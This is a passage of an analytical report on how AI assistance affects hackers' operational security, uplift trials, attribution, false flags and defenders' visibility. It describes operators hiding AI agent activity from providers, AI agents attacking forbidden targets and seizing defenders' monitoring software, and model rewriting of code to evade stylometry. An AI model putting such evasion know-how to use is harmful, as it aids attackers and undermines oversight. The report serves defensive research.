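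Repeated exposures by one operator are a little more informative. Suppose an operator runs ten servers and has an independent 5% chance of leaving each one open. The chance that at least one is open is 40%, but operators with any open servers would have only about 1.2 on average. Seven exposed servers or fourteen open panels therefore suggest a habit, or a faulty setup that someone copied to every machine. Copying is a particular risk with automation, because one bad decision can reach every server before anybody checks it.

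These cases are better evidence of why operators make mistakes than of how often they do. Investigators found most of these operators through their mistakes, but that doesn't determine what else the operators knew or could do. Cisco Talos's study includes a Turkish-speaking operator who hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. AI appeared to make up for the operator's uneven programming skills, but the operator still left passwords exposed and systems poorly separated. Talos also found that skilled hackers got far more out of AI than novices did. If the same is true of state-linked groups, AI could help skilled groups at least as much as less skilled ones.

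Unit 42 describes an operator who tried to hide from the AI companies but left a server exposed to everyone else. The operator routed Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through another company's service to make the activity harder to trace, and changed the tools' settings to limit the records they left. These precautions may have helped, because Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations from the server. The propagandists in OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, by contrast, hid from the public but talked freely to the model.

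The operator was also not a novice who depended on the agent. CybersecAsia reports that the operator stole data from three organisations through manual attacks, while the agent's attempt in a May 2026 session failed. The agent found more than 25,000 installations of one program in China but got into none of them because they all required a login.

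## Controlled tests of AI help to attackers

None of the cases so far can show what the same people would have done without AI. Even the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned had no comparison group. Researchers can create one in an experiment by giving a model to a random half of the participants and setting everyone the same task. Then only chance or AI can explain a difference in the results. That difference is the uplift, or how much more people achieve with AI than they would have without it.

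Researchers have also run models against simulated networks without human help, and asked experts which stages of an attack AI makes easier. The simulations show what a model can do alone, but not how much a particular group would gain from using it. Expert estimates can cover stages that nobody has tested, but they depend on the experts' judgement.

### People with and without a model

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the main randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In the trial, 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half of them could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

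The challenges included three complete attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but that is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. For example, a trial with 40 novices in each group, about half of whom finished, would have a margin of error of about 22 points and could easily miss a real gain of 18.

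AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, perhaps by teaching them the basics or giving them the confidence to continue. Refusals held participants back. A model refused to answer half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up requests. Open-weight models may not impose the same limits, and AISI found that they trailed the best models on hacking tasks by only 6 to 10 months in 2025, and by less in later tests.

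The trial's results soon became outdated. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. No novices took part this time, but the researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. This is strong evidence that AI has increased what the least skilled attackers can do, at least against poorly maintained systems.

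A second experiment studied penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical network.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
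|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| People who broke into an internal system | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who attacked something outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the average gain did not come from a few exceptional participants. People still mattered. When Yu and colleagues ran the same agent alone, it scored 76 but never got into the internal network, though they ran it this way only once.

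The last row of the table has some bearing on operational security. AI users made 505 attempts on forbidden targets and the others made 8, though four people made most of the 505. Real intruders have no permitted targets, but careful ones still limit which machines they touch, because any extra machine may record the visit or be a honeypot. An AI agent that tries unnecessary targets could therefore expose its operators. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether a defender would have noticed the attempts.

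Of the 13 AI users who got into the internal network, 12 entered through the same program. Two of the three people who got in without AI used a different route, and no AI user got in that way.

It is unclear whether AI helps weaker or stronger attackers more. The RAND trial gives weak evidence that novices gain more, but a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggests the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams became much more productive with AI agents, while less skilled teams did worse than similar teams without them. In the competition, 120 teams used AI and 958 did not. If teams chose whether to use AI, the two groups may have differed in other ways. The RAND trial is better designed, but it tested older models and its estimates are imprecise.

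### Models attacking simulated networks alone

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that researchers can attack safely. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

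A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The improvement from three to six could be partly luck, because the samples are small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

Both ranges were easy targets because they had no defenders or defensive tools, and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title broke in during every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

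Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and AISI said its results supported that rating.

AISI had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users, so an ordinary customer should not get these results. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further caveats. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team or incident response. A routing mistake also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

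Zero Energy also left out most of the work in which operational security fails. The models started on an attack machine that AISI had set up, and their only goal was to take over one part of the network. They did not have to rent a server, register a domain, open an email account or pay for anything. SandCat and APT1 gave themselves away at those steps. Even solving Zero Energy every time would therefore not show that a model can avoid mistakes such as registering a domain under its operator's name.

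### Which stages experts expect to become cheaper

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early attempt to find which parts of an attack AI changes most. Their framework uses a standard seven-stage model of an attack, from studying the target and preparing a weapon to stealing or destroying something. They looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most resources from attackers, because AI would make the biggest difference there.

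To check their list, the researchers asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks without AI. The cases included Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Preparing the weapon was a bottleneck in nine attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average in those cases. Studying the target was a bottleneck in seven attacks, where it averaged 19% of the cost.

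The seven stages do not include staying anonymous after the attack, so the survey does not estimate its cost. Rodriguez and colleagues also list the main difficulties of several common types of attack, but they mention hiding the attacker's identity only for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic.

They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 short challenges, and it solved 11. Its best result was 40% in the "operational security" cluster, compared with 6% for exploiting flaws. If each challenge belongs to only one cluster, the published percentages imply that the 40% represents 6 of 15 challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better on these because they required fewer long sequences of exact commands. The score may therefore reflect the format of the challenges more than any ability to hide.

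Rodriguez and colleagues also discuss the result mostly in terms of persistence (keeping access to a network over time) and evading detection after a break-in. They warned that tests were neglecting both. Later tests have begun to address detection, but they still don't cover hiding the operator's identity.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

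The results suggest that AI helps attackers most with getting into systems, running malicious code and causing damage. They suggest it helps less with the other eleven goals in MITRE's catalogue at the time, including evading defences and acquiring servers and accounts. Neither weaker nor stronger attackers consistently gained more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, because the science of modelling AI risk is young and their method has limitations. The experts' estimates of some quantities, such as the number of attempts, also varied widely.

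Their models also do not represent exposure separately. A group that hides better may survive to attack again, but this would appear in the models only as more attempts per year. The low ranking of defence evasion is therefore weak evidence about whether AI would help a group stay anonymous.

### Whether hiding mattered in any test

One AISI exercise did involve real monitoring. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff ran several models against a test copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same detection systems as the original. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150.

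A basic commercial alert system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, such as repeated attempts to assume other users' credentials. But AISI does not report a detection rate, and because its own staff ran the agents, the test did not examine whether defenders could identify who was behind an attack.

The table shows what attackers had to worry about in each test.

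| Test | Was anyone defending? | Did being noticed cost anything? | Did identity need protecting afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND trial and its repeat with Claude Code | No, the targets were passive | No cost reported | No |
| Yu and colleagues | No defenders reported | No cost reported | No |
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | No | No | No |
| Zero Energy | Automatic protection only | Software might block an action, but nobody responded | No |
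| AISI's cloud exercise | Real monitoring systems | They raised alerts, but AISI reports no penalty | No |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Simulated defences in some challenges | It could mean failing a challenge | Only within short, isolated challenges |

None of these tests scores operational security over weeks. The longest typical run, by GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, took 42.6 hours. An eight-hour test is too short for people to get bored with following security rules, but real groups' lapses have lasted much longer. ITG18 was still leaving stolen files in the open a year after IBM had publicised the problem, and UglyGorilla kept a revealing domain for more than eight years.

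Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. The results would be more realistic, but the tests would still mostly measure how well attackers evade detection. A test of operational security needs someone to keep looking for the attackers after they have left the network.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment would need novice and expert teams, and the organisers would randomly choose which teams at each skill level get AI. Professional investigators would then try to identify every team without knowing which ones had AI. The exercise should last several months.

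The organisers would build a simulated internet with victims, hosting companies, domain registrars and social media. Each team would get a fictional employer and a past, including a few forgotten traces like SandCat's old registration. Teams would rent their own servers and choose their own tools. Their commanders would set deadlines, and some members would leave. Teams would earn money for stolen documents and lose it when investigators identified them. The penalty should vary, since ITG18 seems to have suffered little from its mistakes.

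Investigators would get the kinds of evidence they have in real cases, such as victims' logs, domain records and malware samples. For half of the AI-using teams, they would also get the AI company's account records. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the benefit of AI a group loses by leaving records with its provider.

The main outcome would be the number of exposures per operation. The organisers should also record:

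- how long investigators take to name the right team, and how often they name the wrong one
- how serious each exposure is, from one lost server to a member's real name
- how many of a team's operations investigators can link to each other
- how many exposures come from traces that only AI creates, such as an agent's logs
- how often victims notice an intrusion, counted separately as detection evasion.

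The organisers would have to decide in advance what counts as closing the gap. Suppose AI cuts novices' exposures per operation from 0.20 to 0.10 and experts' from 0.05 to 0.01. The difference between them shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09, but the ratio of novices' exposures to experts' rises from four to ten. Both are worth publishing, because the difference shows how many exposures investigators lose and the ratio shows whether weaker groups still stand out.

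Cost is probably the main obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.20 to 0.05 among novices, the organisers would need about 76 operations with AI and 76 without, if all the operations were independent. But operations by the same team would be correlated, because a careless team tends to stay careless. If each team ran ten operations and the correlation between them was 0.1, the organisers would need about 15 teams with AI and 15 without, or 150 operations each. Adding the same number of expert teams would bring the total to 60, and comparing the novices' improvement with the experts' would require still more.

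A much smaller test could at least distinguish missing knowledge from poor discipline. Researchers could give each team servers with a few planted mistakes, then record whether the AI agent points out the mistakes unasked and whether the team fixes them.

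## How AI changes attribution

Attribution means judging who carried out an operation and for whom. A single mistake, such as SandCat's domain registration, can identify a group, but investigators usually have to combine many weaker clues. AI affects some of these clues much more than others.

### How investigators build an attribution

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes three levels of attribution work. Technical staff work out how the intruders got in and what they did. Analysts combine these findings with knowledge of the target and the political situation, and compare rival explanations. Senior officials then ask who was responsible and why, and look for weaknesses in the analysts' reasoning. Certainty tends to fall from one level to the next, because log files can show how someone broke in but rarely why.

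Many attribution clues come from reused code and infrastructure. Duqu, a spying program, shared key modules with the Stuxnet malware. The code was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. Reused servers and domains also link operations, and a rented server may lead investigators to the hosting company's customer records.

Language and working hours help investigators work out where hackers are from. The malware Careto contained Spanish slang that Kaspersky thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. The five indicted APT1 officers set their command-and-control system to go inactive at lunchtime, at night and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of clue easy to fake.

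An operation's targets suggest a motive. For example, malware from one operation searched for the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". Skill and resources can also narrow the list of suspects. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of an Iranian nuclear plant and a place to test their work on the same type of centrifuge, which few governments could have arranged.

Some of the best evidence comes from outside the victim's network. After hackers broke into American military and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators used communications intercepts and human sources, and checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed equipment. This let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private researchers can sometimes do something similar with public material. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced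 the nickname "cpyy" to a man whose online photo album showed military hats and a building in Shanghai, and matched the building to a Chinese army unit's headquarters.

The table rates how AI affects each clue. Nobody has measured these effects, so the ratings are based on the cases in earlier sections.

| Clue | Effect of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reused code | Weakens it | A model can rewrite or replace a tool, though APT36's translated malware kept its old design |
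| Infrastructure | Weakens it slightly | Agents can set up separate servers cheaply, but somebody still has to rent them |
| Language | Weakens it | Models can write fluent text, but operators still type commands and configure their own computers |
| Working hours | Weakens it slightly | Agents can work overnight, but people still give them instructions |
| Targets | Leaves it mostly alone | A government wants the same secrets as before, though AI makes decoy targets cheaper |
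| Apparent skill | Weakens it most | A small crew can run an operation that once needed a large team |
| Outside intelligence | Leaves it alone or strengthens it | AI does not stop informers or intercepts, and AI companies' records are a new source |

Weaker groups have the most to gain from rewriting their code, but new code does not hide the usernames, open folders and old accounts that exposed most of these groups.

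AI may also change who can attribute an attack. Private researchers can publish code and server addresses for others to check, but governments and AI companies keep their intercepts and account records private. Rid and Buchanan already believed that only states could attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. If code becomes less useful for attribution, outsiders will have to trust more attributions that they can't check.

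### Whether sophistication is still a signal

*AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) summarizes the traditional view that sophisticated operations suggested a state and crude ones suggested amateurs or petty criminals. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It cited a political activist using stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy. Each had sustained a campaign against many victims, which would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The undergraduates of GTG-10007 are another example.

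These hand-picked cases show that a small crew can now look like a state team, but not how often this happens. Sophistication is still useful evidence of state involvement as long as state teams show it more often than small crews do. Small crews also still lack some resources that a language model can't supply, such as a hall of centrifuges for testing. But sophistication was never as reliable a sign as the traditional view implied, since a state group could be well funded and still careless, as SandCat was.

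Anthropic still attributed GTG-20006, partly because one operator spoke Russian and his methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. So even on Anthropic's account, attribution is still possible after losing one signal.

WithSecure makes the narrower claim that if a group keeps using AI to replace parts of its toolkit, investigators may find it harder to link the group's operations through stable technical traits. This concerns whether the same attacker carried out two operations, whereas Anthropic's claim is about what kind of attacker carried out an operation.

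WithSecure's claim only partly fits its experience with GREYVIBE. The company could not link the group to an earlier one, but it could still link the group's campaigns to each other through shared malware, infrastructure and behaviour.

The narrower problem, the difficulty of linking operations to one another, may do more damage to attribution because many other clues become useful only once investigators have linked several operations. One intrusion might provide three evenings of activity, which could fit several time zones, while twenty linked intrusions can reveal the group's working week.

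### A worked example

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, suggest modelling attribution as a game in which defenders start with a belief about who the attacker is and revise it as clues arrive. A simple version of the calculation, using only invented numbers, shows what happens when AI weakens one clue.

Investigators initially consider a state team and a small crew equally likely, then find a custom toolkit. Before AI, state teams were eight times as likely as small crews to use one, which would make the odds of a state team 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. With AI, more small crews can build such a toolkit, so state teams are only 1.5 times as likely to use one. The observed working hours, language and targets together are six times as likely if the attacker is a state team.

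| Evidence | Odds before AI | Probability before AI | Odds with AI | Probability with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Custom toolkit | 8 to 1 | 89% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Toolkit, hours, language and targets | 48 to 1 | 98% | 9 to 1 | 90% |

The additional evidence raises the probability back to 90%, about what it once was with the toolkit alone. But when investigators with all the evidence blame a state team, their chance of being wrong is now 10%, up from 2%.

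AI may also change the starting odds. If it brings in enough new attackers that small crews outnumber state teams four to one, the final odds that a state team was responsible fall from 9 to 1 (90%) to 2.25 to 1 (69%).

Investigators can multiply the ratios only if the clues are independent, meaning that for a given type of attacker, one clue doesn't make another more likely. For example, the factor of six might be the product of 2 for hours, 1.5 for language and 2 for targets. If the evidence for both hours and language comes from one computer's regional settings, investigators have counted the same fact twice. Without the language clue, the odds are 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

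Deliberate imitation is worse, because a crew that wants to look like a state team will fake several clues at once. Assume 60% of state teams show all three clues, compared with 10% of small crews that aren't pretending. If a fifth of small crews successfully fake all three, the share of small crews showing them rises to 28%. The ratio drops from 6:1 to about 2.1:1, and the final probability that the group is a state team is 76%.

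Collecting more clues of the same kind would not solve this. At least 20% of small crews would show every clue that the imitators can fake, so these clues could never raise the odds that a state team was responsible more than fivefold. Investigators would need evidence the imitators can't fake, such as an intercepted conversation between the operators and their superiors.

Rid and Buchanan argue that no formula can calculate an attribution, and warn that abstraction "can conceal a lack of insight". Nobody knows how often small crews build custom toolkits, so the example can show which assumptions matter but cannot establish who was behind a real intrusion.

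### Identifying who wrote AI-assisted code

Stylometry identifies authors by their habits, such as how they name variables and lay out lines of code. It has worked well in laboratory tests on human programmers. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) cites a classifier that identified programmers from a pool of 1,600 with 94% accuracy. The programs came from Google Code Jam, a contest in which people solve the same problems, so differences in style stand out. Malware is harder to attribute because investigators often have only the compiled program, and several people may have written it.

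These methods were fragile even without language models. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which deliberate edits fooled two well-known classifiers in 99% of attempts. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that such methods often assume a human wrote the code, and lose accuracy when software reformats it or standardises its style. A language model may make both changes when it rewrites a program.

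Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, tested whether language models can disguise the origin of code. They trained a classifier to recognise which software project a piece of Java code came from, and it was 95% accurate. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite ten samples in various ways, producing 160 versions. The classifier failed to recognise 24% of GPT-3.5's versions and 29% of GPT-4's. Translating the code into another language and back worked best, with 35% of those versions going unrecognised.

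Of the 80 rewritten versions that Pordanesh and Tan could test, 46 still worked, and only 8 of those also fooled the classifier, a success rate of 10%. Current models would probably break far less code, so that rate is out of date. Ten samples are also very few, and the results varied widely between them. One sample fooled the classifier in 12 of its 16 versions, and another in none. Because the classifier identified projects, the results may not apply to identifying individual programmers.

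An attacker could keep rewriting a program until a classifier no longer recognised it, much as GTG-20006's agents did with security products. But the attacker would not know which classifier the investigators used or which of the group's older programs the investigators had, so evading one classifier would provide limited reassurance.

Researchers have had more success identifying the model that wrote a program. Bisztray and colleagues collected 32,000 C programs from eight models. Their classifier correctly identified which of five models wrote a program 95.4% of the time, and distinguished the closely related GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o 97.6% of the time. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.9% accuracy with five models from different companies and 88.5% with twenty. Accuracy stayed above 90% after the researchers removed comments and spacing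 or shortened the names in the code, but heavier obfuscation reduced it.

In these tests, each program came from a model on the researchers' list. Real malware may come from an unlisted model, or from a person who edited the output of two models. Bisztray and colleagues cite another study in which a detector's score for telling AI code from human code fell from 0.95 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect, after a different model paraphrased the code. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that identifying individual models is becoming impractical because there are so many, and proposes identifying families of related models instead.

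*Code Fingerprints* (2026) lists incident investigation among the uses for identifying which model wrote a piece of code, but knowing the model is weak evidence of who used it. If 30% of attackers use a model, finding its style in malware can raise the odds that a suspect group is responsible by a factor of 3.3 at most. A model that hardly any other attackers use would be much stronger evidence.

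### Rewritten text and automated investigators

AI also removes clues from ordinary writing, such as phishing emails and forum posts. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when models rewrote personal stories, the largest changes were in vocabulary and in function words such as "the" and "of", both of which stylometry relies on heavily. The rewritten texts also became more alike, which makes their authors harder to tell apart.

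The method of rewriting may matter less than expected. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) tested several methods against three programs that rank possible authors. On two of its collections of texts, all but one of the methods led to similar attribution risk. Those programs had writing samples from every candidate, whereas investigators may have only a few phishing emails written by a hacker.

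The same techniques can help both investigators and the people they are looking for. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tries to identify the author of a text, works out which features revealed the author's identity, and suggests edits to hide those features.

Investigators who use AI may also introduce new errors. *LCC-LLM* (2026) warns that general-purpose models can invent technical indicators and claims about the threat when they analyse malware. It tries to prevent this by tying each answer to evidence from the code, using about 34,000 Windows programs. An invented claim would be especially harmful if other analysts repeated it, because investigators might then mistake one model's error for several independent findings.

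### False flags before and after AI

A false flag is evidence that an attacker plants so that investigators blame somebody else. The best-known example is Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted computer systems during the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers caused confusion for a while, without help from a language model, by copying hidden file data from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Kaspersky exposed the forgery because the copied data did not match the program that contained it. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with the attack.

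Balassone and colleagues tested whether AI agents could imitate state groups. They ran 20 experiments in which agents using Claude Opus 4.6 posed as one of five groups, including Lazarus and APT28, and attacked simulated networks with AI defenders. Each agent's instructions drew on MITRE's profile of its group. In the ten runs on the easier network, where the agents got furthest, between 55 and 80% of the techniques each agent used appeared in its group's profile. Balassone and colleagues conclude that false flags have become "trivially accessible to any actor with model access".

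That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. MITRE's profiles are long and overlap, so an agent that imitated nobody might also score well. A better test would be whether the agents posing as APT28 matched APT28's profile more closely than the other four profiles. The agents also used no more than about a third of the relevant techniques in any profile, and left out custom malware, deceptive emails and attempts to destroy evidence.

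All the agents began with the same scanning and password guessing, whichever group they were imitating. In eight of the ten runs on the easier network, they took over the defenders' monitoring software. Balassone and colleagues describe the traces the agents left as too generic to tell the groups apart. Such generic behaviour may conceal who is responsible without falsely implicating anyone else. The experiments used one attacking model and mainly one agent framework, so other agents might behave differently.

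A false flag operation in early 2026 involved much more than copying another group's techniques. Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) describes intruders who posed as part of Chaos, a criminal gang that rents out its ransomware. They contacted employees through Microsoft Teams, persuaded them to share their screens and reveal their passwords, and stole data. They then demanded a ransom and published the data on Chaos's website.

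But the intruders never encrypted any files, though ransomware gangs usually do, and the note they claimed to have left on victims' computers did not exist. They also signed their malware with a certificate in the name "Donald Gay", which other researchers had connected to MuddyWater, and used a control server that had also been connected to the group. Rapid7 has moderate confidence that MuddyWater carried out the intrusion.

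Moderate confidence seems right, because the certificate and the server are not fully independent clues. If MuddyWater had shared its tools with criminals, both could have led investigators to the wrong group. The missing encryption is separate evidence that money was not the main goal, but it does not point to Iran in particular.

Nothing in Rapid7's evidence suggests that AI helped with the disguise. MuddyWater had reportedly used another ransomware brand, Qilin, against an Israeli organisation in late 2025. Rapid7 thinks the group may have switched to Chaos after investigators exposed that operation. If so, it learned to change brands but kept using a certificate investigators could recognise.

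The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026) covers another recent case, a spying campaign that Unit 42 observed between October 2025 and April 2026. The attackers planted markers to make their work look like an authorised security test. Several of their scripts also contained notes, probably written by a model, that explained the code to whoever had asked for it. The notes are a clue to how the attackers produced the scripts, but Unit 42 has not tied the campaign to a known group.

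AI probably makes false flags easier, because a model can write comments in another language or imitate another group's published profile in minutes. But it doesn't remove evidence of the real attacker, which is what exposed the Chaos disguise, and a less skilled group is more likely to leave such evidence behind. It is unknown whether false flags have become more common, because investigators can count only the ones they detect.

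False flags that are easier to plant may also be less convincing. Once investigators know that anyone can copy a clue, they will give it less weight, so it will be less likely to get a particular country blamed. The attackers may still benefit if investigators also come to doubt genuine evidence, and that doubt delays sanctions or criminal charges against them.

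## What defenders can still see

Four kinds of observer can catch a hacking group. Victims' security staff watch their own networks, and researchers scan the open internet for attackers' servers. AI companies keep records of what people ask their models to do, and governments have intercepts, informers and legal powers. When a group starts using AI, each observer gains some evidence and most also lose some.

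| Viewpoint | What AI use adds | What AI use removes |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's network | Bursts of rapid commands and retries, and sometimes traffic to an AI service | Time to react, code that matches known malware, and operators' personal habits |
| Scans of the open internet | Agent control panels and agents' saved files | Long-lived servers, if agents keep replacing them |
| AI provider's logs | The entire view, including an operation's preparation | Nothing, because the view is new |
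| Governments' intelligence | AI companies' records, which some governments can demand | Some of the people who might talk or be overheard |

### Thirteen minutes inside an internet provider

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes an intrusion that Microsoft investigated at an unnamed internet service provider. The attackers got in through a custom web application. About seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, they were querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Within 13 minutes they had put web shells on three neighbouring servers. A security team that needs half an hour to look at an alert would have been too late, so only an automatic response could have limited the damage.

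It is less clear how much of this speed came from AI. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the hacked machines communicated with a server hosting a console for CyberStrikeAI, a platform meant for authorised security tests. Microsoft says this ties the operation to the platform but does not show which actions the AI performed. A skilled person with prepared scripts could perhaps also take three similar servers in 13 minutes after finding a route that worked on one. The attackers' reaction to failure is better evidence of AI. They repeatedly changed an account, a setting or a route as soon as something didn't work, while other parts of the attack continued.

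According to Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report*, as summarised by Coker (2026), AI has cut some steps after a break-in from days to minutes without introducing new methods. Defenders therefore know what to look for but have to notice it much sooner.

An attacker who retries so often also leaves more failed attempts in the victim's records. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) advises defenders to investigate whenever a web application opens a command shell and to raise an alert when a server starts forwarding traffic for neighbouring machines. Both checks work even if nobody has seen the attacker's software before.

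### Signatures and behaviour

Signatures, the patterns that identify known malware, lose much of their value if attackers rebuild their malware as soon as a security product recognises it, as GTG-20006's agents did. If defenders need 10 days to recognise each new version and programmers then need 30 days to replace it, security products recognise the current version 75% of the time (30 days out of 40). If an agent replaces it in 1 day, the share falls to 9% (1 day out of 11).

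Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders write them. Some of GTG-20006's programs also used a cruder method, blocking security updates to the victim's computer, so a new signature would never have arrived. Investigators can still use old signatures to search stored files for earlier victims, and each additional victim may provide another clue to who the attackers are.

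Bitdefender considers products that monitor behaviour the answer to APT36's vibeware, and these products should also be better at detecting rebuilt malware. But they raise more false alarms, because administrators and backup software open mailboxes just as an email thief does. Rapid bursts of commands may also become a weaker warning sign as companies run their own AI agents on the same servers.

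Behaviour is also a poor guide to identity. Microsoft found seven more intrusions with the same style of commands, way of naming tasks and pattern of failed attempts followed by fixes. The victims included a government organisation and a national rail operator. According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft could not tie the seven to one operator or campaign. Unrelated people using the same agent software would probably produce the same style. Victims may therefore get better at detecting AI agents in their networks but learn less about who sent them.

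### Scans of the open internet

The intrusion at the internet provider also shows how one source of evidence can fill gaps in another. The victim's records contained an address, and the web page at that address was the attackers' console. Over the following weeks, the operator replaced the console with a modified version of another tool, ARTEX, but kept the same infrastructure, so Microsoft could follow the change. Reusing infrastructure is an ordinary failure of operational security, and having an AI platform did not prevent it.

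An exposed server now reveals far more than it used to because of the files that agents save. But agents can also set up and discard servers quickly, which gives scanners less time to find them. A scanner that checks every address once a week has a 29% chance of catching a server that exists for two days. It still has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten such servers, provided it can recognise them. Disposable servers therefore limit what each discovery reveals more than they hide the group.

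### The AI provider's logs

AI providers can watch attackers prepare before a victim or a scanner can detect anything. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check that its attack code worked. Anthropic drew partly on GTG-20006's planning when it counted the organisations the group had targeted, so it may have been able to warn some of them before an attack.

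The provider can also connect accounts to people, as Anthropic did with the undergraduates of GTG-10007. It may have a phone number, payment details and a record of the person's other requests. Evidence on a victim's server seldom identifies a person so directly.

Some malware queries an AI model during an attack, which lets the model's provider see part of what it is doing. PROMPTSPY, Android spyware, sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Google therefore receives requests from infected phones and can cut off the spyware's access to Gemini. But its developers can send it a new Gemini key through their own control server, so they may be able to restore that access.

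Early warning can also come from ordinary security research rather than a provider's logs. Through such research, Google discovered that criminals planned to use a previously unknown flaw in a mass attack, and it thinks the discovery may have prevented the attack. An AI model very probably helped find the flaw, but Google does not believe it was Gemini.

### Law, retention, privacy and sharing

Preparation is ambiguous evidence of hacking, because a student, a professional tester and a spy may all ask a model to explain the same flaw. If 100 of a service's million users are hackers, a classifier that catches 90 of them and flags one in a thousand of the other users will flag about 1,000 innocent people. Investigators would have to look through the conversations of about eleven innocent users for every hacker they found. A more sensitive classifier would find more hackers but would usually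 intrude on more innocent users.

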